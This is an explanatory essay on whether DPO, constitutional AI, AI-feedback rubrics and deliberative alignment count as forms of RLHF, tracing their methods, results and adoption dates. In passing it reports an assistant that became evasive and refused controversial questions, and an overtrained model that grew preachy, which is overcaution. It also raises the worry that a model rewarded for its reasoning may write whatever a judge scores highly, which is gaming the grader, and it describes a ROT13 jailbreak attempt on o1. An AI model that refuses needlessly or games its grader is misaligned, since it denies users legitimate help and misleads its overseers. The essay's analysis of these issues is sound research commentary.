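It's a good argument, but it only shows that the two methods start from the same information. They could still learn different things from it. The comparison with TRPO and PPO is also a little generous, because either of those algorithms can work with any source of reward. In the 2023 post, Lambert wondered what DPO would lose by giving up that flexibility. A separate reward can come from running a program's tests or from a toxicity score. A new kind of preference data might also need a new derivation before DPO could use it. Lambert added that the leading labs kept the reward model separate.

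### An example with two answers

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and people prefer A 60% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, A's reward exceeds B's by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

The formula for the best model multiplies the reference odds of A against B, which are 0.25, by $e^{0.41/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 1, the multiplier is about 1.5 and the odds rise to about 0.375, so the best model still gives answer B about 73% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the multiplier is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and the odds rise to about 14.4, so the best model gives answer A about 94% of the time. The best model favors A when $\beta$ is below about 0.29.

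With the heavier penalty, even RLHF done perfectly produces a model that usually gives the less popular answer. The penalty is meant to keep the model near its starting point, and a 60–40 preference is too weak to overcome it.

DPO's result here depends on the labels. If the dataset records many votes, 60% for A and 40% for B, the DPO loss is lowest at exactly the same models, so the two methods agree. If it records only that A beat B, a higher probability for A always lowers the loss, so the minimum is at 100% A whatever the value of $\beta$.

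### When the equivalence fails

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argued that the two methods share an objective only if the best RLHF model prefers the human-preferred answer in every pair, an assumption Rafailov and colleagues had left unstated. This requires any leaning of the reference model towards the worse answer to be smaller than the reward gap divided by $\beta$. In the example, the reference model's log-odds for A are about −1.39. The reward term adds only 0.41 when $\beta$ is 1, which is too little to offset this, but it adds 4.1 when $\beta$ is 0.1, which is enough.

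Yang and colleagues found that the assumption failed for 45.5% of pairs in a standard preference dataset, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model and $\beta$ at 0.1. The reward term averaged only 0.20, while the reference model's log-odds had a standard deviation of about 47. Differences in answer length probably account for much of that spread. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a long answer usually gets a much lower probability than a short one, however good it is.

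Where the assumption fails, RLHF's best model keeps the reference model's ordering, but the DPO loss still pushes the model towards the preferred answer. In practice, DPO may stall before that answer ranks first, because its loss measures improvement over the reference model and can fall a long way before the ordering changes. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, the label is "A beat B", and training has raised the model's probability of choosing A over B from 20% to 40%. The loss on this pair has dropped from 0.69 to 0.32, but B is still the more likely answer. The weight on the pair has also fallen from 0.5 to 0.27, so further progress is slower. Yang and colleagues tracked the share of pairs in this state during training. It rose and then fell, but many pairs got stuck just before their order would have flipped.

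They also deliberately made the reference model worse by training it on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. The assumption then failed for 53% to 60% of pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, the DPO models trained from these references had length-corrected win rates of 15% to 17%. Yang and colleagues' own method, which adds a margin to the DPO loss, reached 24% to 28%. This is decent evidence that a bad reference model hurts DPO. It is weaker evidence about RLHF, because they didn't train an RLHF model, and by their own formula RLHF would inherit some of the bad ordering too.

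The theorem seems weaker than its wording suggests. Yang and colleagues use labels in Bradley–Terry proportions, like the 60–40 votes in the example, to prove that DPO matches RLHF, but count labels in only one direction to prove that it doesn't. One-sided labels push DPO past the RLHF answer even where the assumption holds (to 100% A instead of 94%), and with proportionate labels the two methods agree even where it fails. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra works either way. The difference between the methods in the example comes from the labels, and one-sided labels don't affect only DPO. A reward model with no limits on its scores would also keep widening the gap between A and B if it saw only such labels.

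Answers that nobody compared are a more serious problem for the equivalence. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) describes DPO as a reformulation of RLHF under a strong "all-policy" assumption, roughly that the model in training could take on any distribution over answers, and notes that DPO has no explicit penalty for drifting from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and a third answer, C, probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Training on comparisons that favor A over B could change these to 0.1, 0.05 and 0.85. The DPO loss would fall because A has become more likely relative to B, but the model would now mostly write C, which no person has judged. In RLHF, the model would write C during training, the reward model would score it, and the penalty would discourage the drift.

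The first part of this happens in real training. In *Lecture 6*, part of a 2026 course, Lambert shows a DPO run on a small Olmo model in which the gap between preferred and rejected answers widens even as the probability of the preferred answers falls. *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* objects more generally that the usual account of DPO as equivalent to RLHF may not hold under the constraints of actual training.

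### Which method does better

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out when DPO and RLHF should give different results, scoring each trained model on the RLHF objective with the true reward. They first assumed unlimited data and perfect optimisation, in which case the answer depends on what the reward model and the policy can represent.

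| Reward model can represent the true reward | Language model can represent the best policy | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Yes | No | RLHF, or a tie |
| No | Yes | DPO, or a tie |
| No | No | Neither if both have the same limits, otherwise it varies |

If only the language model is too weak, RLHF still learns the right goal and then finds the best model it can reach. DPO fits the comparisons as closely as it can, but the model that fits them best may not be the one that scores highest. If only the reward model is too weak, RLHF optimises the wrong score, while DPO avoids the problem because it has no separate reward model. This can matter in practice, as OpenAI's reward model for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT had only 6 billion parameters.

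RLHF has a further advantage when data is limited. A reward model only has to score a finished answer. DPO's implicit reward is built from the probabilities of successive tokens, so at each token it also has to account for everything that might follow, which is more complicated to learn. Shi and colleagues constructed a two-token task in which the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. Learning the reward takes on the order of $k\log d$ examples, while DPO needs on the order of $d$. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, that is roughly 90 examples versus 10,000, ignoring constants. They saw the same tendency with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, where reward models did better than DPO's implicit rewards as the training sets shrank.

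They suspect that cases favouring RLHF are more common, because rewards are usually simpler than the policies that maximise them. *Beyond RLHF* also gives a stronger guarantee for a method resembling RLHF than for one resembling DPO. These results answer the argument about information fairly directly, since two methods can learn from the same comparisons but need very different numbers of them.

Results from large models are mixed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta tried PPO and found that DPO needed less computing power and performed better, especially at following instructions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) instead used RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, because earlier work on similar data had found it substantially better than both DPO and PPO. RLOO raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, from 62 to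 87, but the paper doesn't include a DPO run for comparison. Lambert thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data.

### Who has used DPO

For the first few months, hardly anyone got good results with DPO. Lambert attributes this to the time it took to find suitable data and settings, in particular surprisingly low learning rates. The breakthrough came in October 2023 with *Zephyr*, an open model with 7 billion parameters. When asked to "roast" the user, the version with only supervised tuning listed insults, while the DPO version offered constructive criticism.

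| Model | Date | Use of DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | October 2023 | First well-known DPO model |
| Tülu 2 | November 2023 | Scaled to 70 billion parameters |
| Llama 3 | Paper in July 2024 | Several rounds with fresh comparisons |
| Nemotron 4 340B | 2024 | One stage of training |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | Pairs that include the model's own answers |
| SmolLM 3 | July 2025 | Applied to written-out reasoning |
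| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | Applied to written-out reasoning |
| LFM2 | November 2025 | Adjusted for length, followed by reinforcement learning |
| Nemotron 3 | December 2025 | Combined with a second loss |

Zephyr was available to outside users, so the lag from DPO's publication to its adoption is five months. If adoption requires use in a large company's flagship model, the lag extends to Llama 3 and is at most 14 months.

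All the models in the table are open. In the 2026 lecture, Lambert asked why DPO comes up so rarely at the frontier when so many models have used it well. Lambert hypothesized that most labs have the engineers to run methods that can achieve better results, and that DPO is a path to a good model "but not to the best model". The companies with the strongest closed models publish little about their training, so this is hard to check.

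Many of these developers also changed DPO before using it. Meta trained in rounds, each mainly using new comparisons of answers from the best models of earlier rounds. This brings back some of the ongoing labeling that Christiano and colleagues had thought necessary in 2017. Meta also trained a reward model to pick good answers for supervised fine-tuning, and modified the DPO stage to keep the probability of preferred answers from falling.

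### SLiC-HF, the method that came first

DPO wasn't the first method of its kind. On 17 May 2023, days before DPO appeared, a group at Google published a close relative. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained a model on compared answers with the loss

$$\max\left(0,\;m-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)$$

The first part trains the model to favour the preferred answer by a fixed margin $m$. The second keeps the probability of some good answer $y_0$ high so that the model stays close to its supervised starting point, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part.

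Zhao and colleagues tested two versions on the Reddit summaries of Stiennon and colleagues. The direct version, like DPO, trained on the human comparisons without a reward model. A model trained to rank summaries ranked its output above human-written summaries 83% of the time, but its summaries kept getting longer during training. The other version used the ranking model to sort the language model's own samples into better and worse, and reached 86%. Human raters preferred its summaries to those of Stiennon and colleagues' RLHF model by 66% to 34%, even though the RLHF model was about eight times the size. The preferred summaries were a little longer, and at equal length the two models were about even.

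SLiC-HF closely resembles DPO. Yang and colleagues proved that when $\beta$ is very large, the DPO loss has the same shape as the first part of the SLiC-HF loss, with the reference model's log-odds in place of $m$. Meta's modified DPO is arguably closer to SLiC-HF than the published DPO is in how it protects preferred answers.

Lambert counts SLiC-HF as technically the first modern method of this type, but says it "did not catch on" for a combination of reasons that are hard to untangle. Performance may be one of them. When Yang and colleagues compared the methods on the same Llama model, DPO had a length-corrected win rate of 25% and SLiC-HF had 15%, but they ran this test years after developers had made their choice.

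The developers of Zephyr and Llama 3 named DPO as their method, and Meta cited Rafailov and colleagues for it. If resemblance were enough for adoption, both models would also count as adoptions of SLiC-HF, which would then have a lag of about five months. But if the lag is supposed to measure how long a paper takes to reach a product, SLiC-HF has no adoption in this record and therefore no lag. Influence matters, then, but it can't be the only test, because every paper in a list of references would count as adopted. The SLiC-HF and DPO papers came out so close together that the choice between them hardly affects the dates here, though it would affect them a great deal if the earlier paper were a forgotten one from ten years before.

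SLiC-HF is also a problem for the view that DPO counts as RLHF because the two share an objective. Zhao and colleagues didn't derive their loss from that objective, so by this standard SLiC-HF would be a different method from RLHF, even though its direct version trains on the same comparisons in almost the same way as DPO.

### DPO under the three readings

Under the strict reading, DPO is not a form of RLHF because it lacks the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Few uses of DPO count as adoptions of it either, because Meta and others altered the method.

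The purpose reading includes DPO, which has the same aim as RLHF. It also includes SLiC-HF and FeedME, the supervised method OpenAI was using in January 2022.

The core-element reading is harder to apply. The core suggested earlier was learning a reward from human comparisons and then optimising the model against it. A defender of DPO can reply that it does learn a reward, and that the trained model is already the best one for that reward. Judged by the patent test of function, way and result, DPO has the same function and often a similar result, but it works in a different way. It also merges learning the goal with learning the behaviour that achieves it, which Christiano and colleagues deliberately kept separate. FeedME failed this test because it lacked a reward model and reinforcement learning, so it would be inconsistent to pass DPO. DPO is better described as a separate method that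 descends from RLHF, with its own starting date of May 2023. Llama 3 is more borderline, because Meta kept the human comparisons and a reward model and left out only the reinforcement learning.

Someone who follows Lambert and treats the objective and the data as the core will reach the opposite conclusion, and that's a reasonable position. But if DPO counts as RLHF because it shares the objective, the original proposal dates from 2019, not 2017. The derivation of DPO needs the penalty for drifting from the reference model. If $\beta$ is zero, the best model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, and nobody can recover the rewards from it. That penalty dates from Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 work, and Rafailov and colleagues set out Ziegler and colleagues' version of RLHF at the start of their paper.

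## Reward models trained on AI judgements

DPO keeps RLHF's human comparisons but drops the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps both of those steps but takes its comparisons from an AI model. If the human judge is a core element of RLHF, RLAIF is a different method, regardless of how many other components they share.

The training code can't settle whether a reward model trained on AI judgements counts as adoption of the original proposal, because the code works the same way wherever the labels come from. Christiano and colleagues relied on this in 2017 when they ran their ablation experiments with simulated labels, but they still called the method learning from human preferences.

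### How constitutional AI works

The best-known form of AI feedback is Constitutional AI. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without human labels of harmfulness. Anthropic had used human labels before, and its crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. The assistant trained on those labels often refused to discuss controversial questions, and one objectionable request could leave it evasive for the rest of the conversation.

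The new method replaces those labels with a "constitution", a short list of principles in plain English. It starts from a model that Anthropic had trained with ordinary RLHF only to be helpful, so the model complies with most harmful requests.

The method begins with critique and revision. The model answers a prompt designed to draw out a harmful response. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The software then prompts the model to identify what is harmful in its answer, and the model writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the answer, the model advises against the idea. Bai and colleagues repeated this four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a model generated the rest.

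Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and asking large models directly for a revision, without a critique, worked about as well. Bai and colleagues kept the critique step mainly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to see. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and adding more principles didn't noticeably change the harmlessness scores.

In the second step, fine-tuning, Bai and colleagues trained a fresh pretrained model to give the revised answers directly, with no critique in between. They mixed in the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts so that the new model would stay useful. The fine-tuned model is a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

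Next, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, the two answers marked A and B, and one principle drawn from a second set of 16, then compares the answers. One principle is to pick the less harmful answer, the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. Bai and colleagues used the probabilities that the feedback model assigned to "A" and "B" as the label.

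The fourth step is to train a reward model, which Anthropic calls a preference model, on these comparisons. If the feedback model gives the first answer a probability of $p$, the loss for that pair is

$$-p\,\log\sigma\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\right)-(1-p)\,\log\sigma\left(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\right)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability, as before. The loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is $\log\left(p/(1-p)\right)$. With $p$ at 0.6, that gap is about 0.41. With $p$ at 1, there is no lowest point, and training keeps pushing the two scores apart. A single human vote has this problem, which also caused trouble for DPO.

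Bai and colleagues found that training on probabilities worked much better than training on all-or-nothing labels. They also tried having the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. It then usually gave one answer almost all the probability, so they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. This limited the target difference between the two answers' reward scores to at most 0.41.

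The last step is reinforcement learning against the preference model, and it is the same as in Anthropic's RLHF.

Bai and colleagues still used human labels for helpfulness. They mixed 135,296 of those comparisons with 182,831 from the feedback model, so people supplied about 43% of the preference model's data. The model that wrote the critiques had also been trained on human feedback, through RLHF.

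### What Anthropic found

To test the result, crowdworkers talked with two models at once and picked the better answer at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 snapshots of models at different stages of training. Bai and colleagues turned these choices into Elo scores. The constitutional models with 52 billion parameters scored significantly higher for harmlessness than the RLHF models, including the one Anthropic had trained on human labels of harm. They were also less harmful at any given level of helpfulness.

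The comparison is not quite fair to RLHF. When Anthropic collected the human harm labels, it asked workers to choose the more harmless answer, which favoured evasion. For the new tests, it told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. As Bai and colleagues acknowledged, the RLHF model was trained on one standard and tested on another. The result is good evidence that AI labels under written principles can beat that particular set of human labels, but much weaker evidence about how people would have done with the new instructions.

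A practical advantage of written principles is that a developer can change the standard without collecting new labels. When Bai and colleagues trained their model for too long, it became preachy and told users things like "you are valid, valued, and cared for". They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve.

### AI and human feedback on equal terms

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024, first published in 2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google ran a cleaner comparison. They trained one reward model on people's labels and another on labels from a large PaLM 2 model, then used each to train a copy of the same small PaLM 2 model. The AI judge tended to favour an answer because of its position, so they showed it every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Human raters then compared the finished models.

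| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to supervised tuning | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to supervised tuning | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| Direct AI feedback preferred to supervised tuning | 74% | 66% |

The small differences between AI and human feedback are not statistically significant. For harmlessness, raters marked each answer separately and judged 88% of answers harmless with AI feedback, 76% with human feedback and 64% with supervised tuning alone. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. The models they tested are long out of date and current judges are far more capable, so there's little reason to think AI feedback has become less competitive.

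The direct version goes further and drops the reward model. An ordinary reward model learns from answers that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning, and it becomes less reliable as training changes those answers. In direct AI feedback, the judge instead rates each new answer from 1 to 10 as the language model produces it. Lee and colleagues took the judge's probability for each rating and computed the average

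$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

If the judge gives a probability of 30% to a rating of 7, 50% to 8 and 20% to 9, the score is the weighted average, 7.9. The scores were then rescaled to run from −1 to 1 and used as rewards. On summaries, raters preferred this direct version to ordinary AI feedback with a judge of the same size 60% of the time. On helpful dialogue, the judge was the same model that training started from, so the model improved by training on its own ratings.

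| Element | RLHF | Constitutional AI, 2022 | Direct AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | People | People for helpfulness, AI for harmlessness | AI |
| How the judgement is stored | Separate reward model | Separate reward model | Not stored, since the judge scores every new answer |
| How the model is optimised | Reinforcement learning | Supervised tuning on revisions, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
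| What the model is shown | Prompts | Principles while writing revisions, then only prompts | Prompts |

In one respect, direct AI feedback is closer to the 2017 method than InstructGPT is, because the judge keeps assessing new behaviour throughout training.

The researchers' own descriptions don't settle whether training reward models on AI judgements counts as RLHF. Lee and colleagues' abstract calls AI feedback "a promising alternative" to RLHF, which implies a different method, but their subtitle, "Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with AI Feedback", implies that it is still RLHF. Bai and colleagues are also inconsistent, writing that constitutional AI "partially replaces" RLHF and, later in the same paper, that it can be thought of as an extension of RLHF.

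### Whether RLHF was already AI feedback

Bai and colleagues also argued that constitutional AI continues a move towards AI supervision that RLHF had already started. In RLHF, they pointed out, the reward already comes from an AI preference model and not from a person watching the training.

The argument is correct that InstructGPT's reward came from a model, since no contractor read the answers as reinforcement learning scored them. But it confuses the reward model, which delivers the score, with the labellers, who set the standard behind it. Different labellers would produce a different reward model. Anthropic had already seen labellers' preferences shape an assistant when its workers rewarded evasive answers and the assistant became evasive.

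In constitutional AI, the harmlessness labels depend on the wording of the principles and on what the feedback model learned in pretraining about words like "ethical", not on workers' choices between pairs of answers. The argument therefore shows that AI feedback stores judgements in the same way as RLHF, but not that the feedback model and human workers are interchangeable as judges.

A defender could reply that people still judge indirectly, because they write the principles. This has some merit, but a principle describes a kind of answer, and the person who writes it never has to look at a real one. The 2017 method was also meant for goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a reward function, whereas constitutional AI works only if a written description is good enough for the judge to apply. A defender could also say that the feedback model learned its values from human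 text, but then too many things would count as human feedback, including plain next-word prediction.

### The proposals for AI-assisted supervision

AI feedback may also derive from proposals two groups made in 2018 to use AI to help people supervise tasks too difficult for a person to judge alone.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification. Suppose the question is which risks in a hundred-page design document are the biggest. A person splits it into smaller questions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The developers then train the model to give the combined answer on its own. In each later round, copies of the improved model assist the person, so together they can handle harder questions.

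They wrote that the human "must be involved" because nothing else defines what a good answer is. But their experiments used a hand-coded program instead of a human to split up five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. As they acknowledged, the experiments didn't test whether people can split up real tasks. A footnote in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) also says that amplification needn't always use an actual human.

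*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling. A developer trains an agent on human feedback, then uses it to help people evaluate a more capable agent. The paper's example is an AI that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop to help the user give feedback. Leike and colleagues described recursive reward modelling as an instance of iterated amplification with reward modelling in place of imitation.

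| Element | Iterated amplification | Recursive reward modelling | Constitutional AI, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursion | Each model assists in training the next | Each agent assists in evaluating the next | One round |
| Decomposition | A person splits the question | The user splits the evaluation | None |
| Human at the root | Chooses subquestions and combines the answers | Gives the final judgement | Writes principles and labels helpfulness |
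| Intended tasks | Too hard for a person to judge | Too hard for a person to judge | Ones that crowdworkers could judge |

Constitutional AI is slightly recursive, since one model writes the critiques and revisions that train the next. Bai and colleagues suggested updating the preference model with new AI labels during training, but left this for later. In each comparison, the feedback model judges the whole answer against one principle chosen at random, and many of the principles are nearly the same. The principles therefore don't decompose the task, although they look as if they do.

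The most serious change is that a person no longer makes the decision about harm. Both 2018 proposals use AI to help a person decide, whereas in constitutional AI a person contributes only the principles and the AI applies them. AI feedback keeps one round of recursion and the general idea that AI can make supervision cheaper and extend its reach, which is a weak basis for calling it a descendant of either proposal.

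The evidence of influence is a little stronger. Bai and colleagues cited iterated amplification as an example of the long discussion about scaling supervision, and they thanked Paul Christiano for discussions. Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2017 RLHF paper, the iterated amplification paper and the constitutional AI paper. But these links are about equally good evidence of influence from RLHF and from iterated amplification, and RLHF is the method Bai and colleagues said they were extending.

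### From principles to rubrics

Many developers now use AI judges with a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an answer. OpenAI was doing a version of this by early 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company gave GPT-4 a rubric written by people and had it classify answers from the model in training, for example as a refusal in the desired style or as disallowed content. These classifications were an additional source of reward during RLHF.

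This was a form of direct AI feedback, and OpenAI released GPT-4 before Lee and colleagues described their version. OpenAI cited papers by Glaese and colleagues and by Perez and colleagues as related work on the technique, not constitutional AI. As with SLiC-HF and DPO, a close resemblance between two methods is poor evidence that one came from the other. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes a later OpenAI version that breaks the rubric into true-or-false statements, for example that the answer says the model can't comply. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true.

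Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k,x,y)$$

Here $c_k$ is one of $K$ criteria, $w_k$ is its weight and $s$ is the judge's score on that criterion. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 3 for naming likely causes and 2 for plain language. An answer that does everything except name the causes gets 7 out of 10.

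Shan and Shao treat constitutions and rubrics as the same kind of object. A constitution sets criteria before anyone knows the prompt, and a rubric adapts them to a particular prompt. Anthropic still uses a constitution for AI judgements. In January 2026, it wrote that Claude uses its constitution to rank possible responses and that these rankings can help train future versions.

Recent research has tended to give people a smaller role. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used off-the-shelf AI judges with checklists and presented the method as an alternative to training on preferences. In *Autorubric* (2026), experts still wrote the criteria, about seven for each of 402 prompts, and the AI judge cost roughly $12 for the whole training run. The average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then fell. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains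 even the judge on AI output, using the median verdicts of several frontier models.

In *Rubricon* (2026), a model also generates the rubrics. The paper trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 medical prompts and tested it on 500 others against rubrics written by experts. Trained with these generated rubrics, it scored higher at every checkpoint than when trained with rubrics from a rival generator. The same Gemini model applied the rubrics in training and in the test, so some of the gain could come from learning how Gemini grades rather than from better answers.

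The rival generator, from work at Meta described in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), repeatedly splits broad criteria into finer ones and removes those that overlap or favor the wrong responses. Training one small model with these rubrics raised its reward by up to 160%, compared with 10–20% for earlier rubric methods.

Rubrics bring back part of the 2018 proposals that constitutional AI had left out. They split "is this a good answer?" into many smaller checks, which is close to what Leike and colleagues had in mind for the fantasy novel. Leike and colleagues also warned that the split has to cover everything, because an agent may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction, and Meta's researchers complained that existing rubrics often have gaps. But in Leike and colleagues' version a person considers the assistants' findings and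 gives the verdict, whereas with rubrics a formula adds up the scores.

Rubrics also vary in how much human judgement they involve. In RLHF, people judge particular answers. An expert who writes a rubric for one prompt has thought about the question but hasn't seen the answer. Someone who writes a constitution has seen neither, and a machine-generated rubric may have no human author at all. It seems best to count a method as RLHF only if people judge particular answers, because only then can they correct the model for something they hadn't thought of in advance.

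### When constitutional AI reached users

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) came out on 15 December 2022, and the first general release of Claude followed 89 days later, on 14 March 2023. The announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023), doesn't mention constitutional AI. It describes Claude only as based on the company's research into helpful, honest and harmless systems.

Later statements from Anthropic supply most of the missing information about its use of constitutional AI on Claude. A footnote in its April 2023 policy note, *Constitutional AI*, says that the principles in the research are not the set the company "uses" for Claude, which implies that Claude had its own principles by then. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) lists constitutional AI among the training methods for Claude 3 and its predecessors. In the January 2026 post, Anthropic dated its first use of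 the method on Claude models to 2023.

The March release is consistent with all of this, although no single statement confirms it. If adoption happened between the start of 2023 and the end of April, the lag is between two weeks and four and a half months. Companies including Notion and Quora had used Claude in a closed trial for a few months before March. Counting that trial as a deployment would shorten the lag, but going by Anthropic's dates, the earliest trial models probably didn't have constitutional training.

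### The verdict for each parent

| Reading | RLHF, 2017 | Iterated amplification, 2018 | Recursive reward modelling, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | No | No | No |
| Core-element | Only for the part with human labels | No | No |
| Purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the strict reading, AI feedback doesn't count as adoption of any of the three proposals, since it replaces RLHF's human judges and lacks the decomposition and human decisions of the 2018 proposals. Under the purpose reading, it counts as adoption of all three. Like RLHF, it trains models on goals that nobody can write as a reward function, and Bai and colleagues shared the 2018 proposals' aim of supervising systems that people can't supervise alone. The purpose reading therefore doesn't determine whether to measure the time to adoption from 2017 or 2018.

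Under the core-element reading, whether constitutional AI counts as an adoption of RLHF depends on which part is in question. The 2022 system uses RLHF for helpfulness, with human comparisons, a reward model and reinforcement learning. If Anthropic used the published recipe for Claude, then Claude is an adoption of both RLHF and constitutional AI. The AI labels for harmlessness are new, so the time to their adoption should be measured from December 2022. A system with no human comparisons, like the one Lee and colleagues tested, isn't RLHF. A developer who trains on AI-labelled pairs with DPO also omits the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

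The source of the labels is hard to treat as a detail. If a learned reward and reinforcement learning were enough for a method to count as learning from human feedback, then a method whose reward model was trained to imitate ROUGE, the word-overlap score for summaries, would also count.

The core-element test gives a clearer result for the 2018 proposals, because constitutional AI has no decomposition and no person makes the final judgement. Rubric rewards are closer to recursive reward modelling because they split up the evaluation. They would count as a version of it if a person used the AI's findings to decide how good the answer was.

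## Deliberative alignment and the dispute over constitutional AI

Constitutional AI gives its written principles to an AI judge. Deliberative alignment also gives a judge written rules, but it trains the model that answers users to recall those rules and reason about them before responding. The participants in the dispute do not question this description, but they disagree about whether the extra training makes deliberative alignment a new method, and so whether its adoption lag starts in December 2022 or December 2024.

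### How the method works

In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) traced many safety failures to two features of ordinary training. Models had to answer immediately, even in difficult cases, and they had to infer the standard from large sets of labelled examples instead of being taught the rules. The proposed method needs a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers.

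OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, without any safety data, and a set of prompts sorted into safety categories, such as privacy, erotic content and illicit behaviour. Each category has its own specification, a text that sets out which answers are safe.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, who later adapted the method for GPT-5, described the next step in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). The software adds the relevant specification to each prompt, with an instruction to consult it, and records the model's reasoning and answer. The model cites the rules as it reasons because they are in its prompt.

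A judge model that can also see the specification then filters out the bad examples. OpenAI removes the specification from the remaining prompts and fine-tunes the model on the user's request, followed by the reasoning and the answer. The model has to learn the content of the rules because it must now cite them without having them in its prompt.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers safety-related prompts without the specification, and a judge that has the specification scores the answers. People wrote the specification, but the training needs no human-written reasoning or answers.

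OpenAI published an example of the finished model, o1, responding to a disguised request. A user writes in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The user wants an untraceable way to take payments for a porn site, so that the police can't find the owner. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the question, notices the trick, compares the request with the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

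Scott Alexander pointed out in *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* that OpenAI selects for good reasoning only during fine-tuning and avoids doing so during reinforcement learning. A model rewarded for its reasoning might learn to write whatever reasoning the judge scores highly. Alexander compared this to a history teacher he had who graded pupils' reflections on their homework. The pupils all wrote about seeking out original sources, though they had used Wikipedia.

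### What OpenAI found

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. One test, StrongREJECT, contains harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to break its rules. Another, XSTest, contains harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse. Developers can easily improve one score at the expense of the other by making a model refuse more or less often. o1 achieved a better trade-off than the other models, and OpenAI also reported good results on kinds of safety problems not covered in training.

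These comparisons are weak evidence about the method itself. o1 differed from the other models in many ways besides its safety training, including being better at reasoning in general. The commentary *On Deliberative Alignment* adds that people had designed the jailbreaks against models without this training, so new ones aimed at o1's chain of thought might work better. Alexander noted that o1 scored only about 95% on the benchmark in OpenAI's chart, even though refusing bad requests in a chat is the easy part of alignment.

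In experiments that removed parts of the training, Guan and colleagues found that fine-tuning gave the model a strong initial tendency to reason safely and that reinforcement learning then refined this reasoning. The reinforcement learning stage, with its AI judge and written rules, is the part that looks most like constitutional AI. If that stage had produced the whole gain, deliberative alignment would be hard to tell apart from AI feedback applied to a reasoning model.

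But the fine-tuning stage teaches the model the text of the rules, shows it what careful reasoning looks like, and gives it thousands of good answers to imitate. Removing the whole stage can't show which of these helped.

### The exchange between Chan and Barak

In December 2024 Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, described deliberative alignment as a straightforward application of constitutional AI to o1. Boaz Barak, who co-wrote the paper, replied that the difference was fundamental, because the model in constitutional AI doesn't know the principles when it answers.

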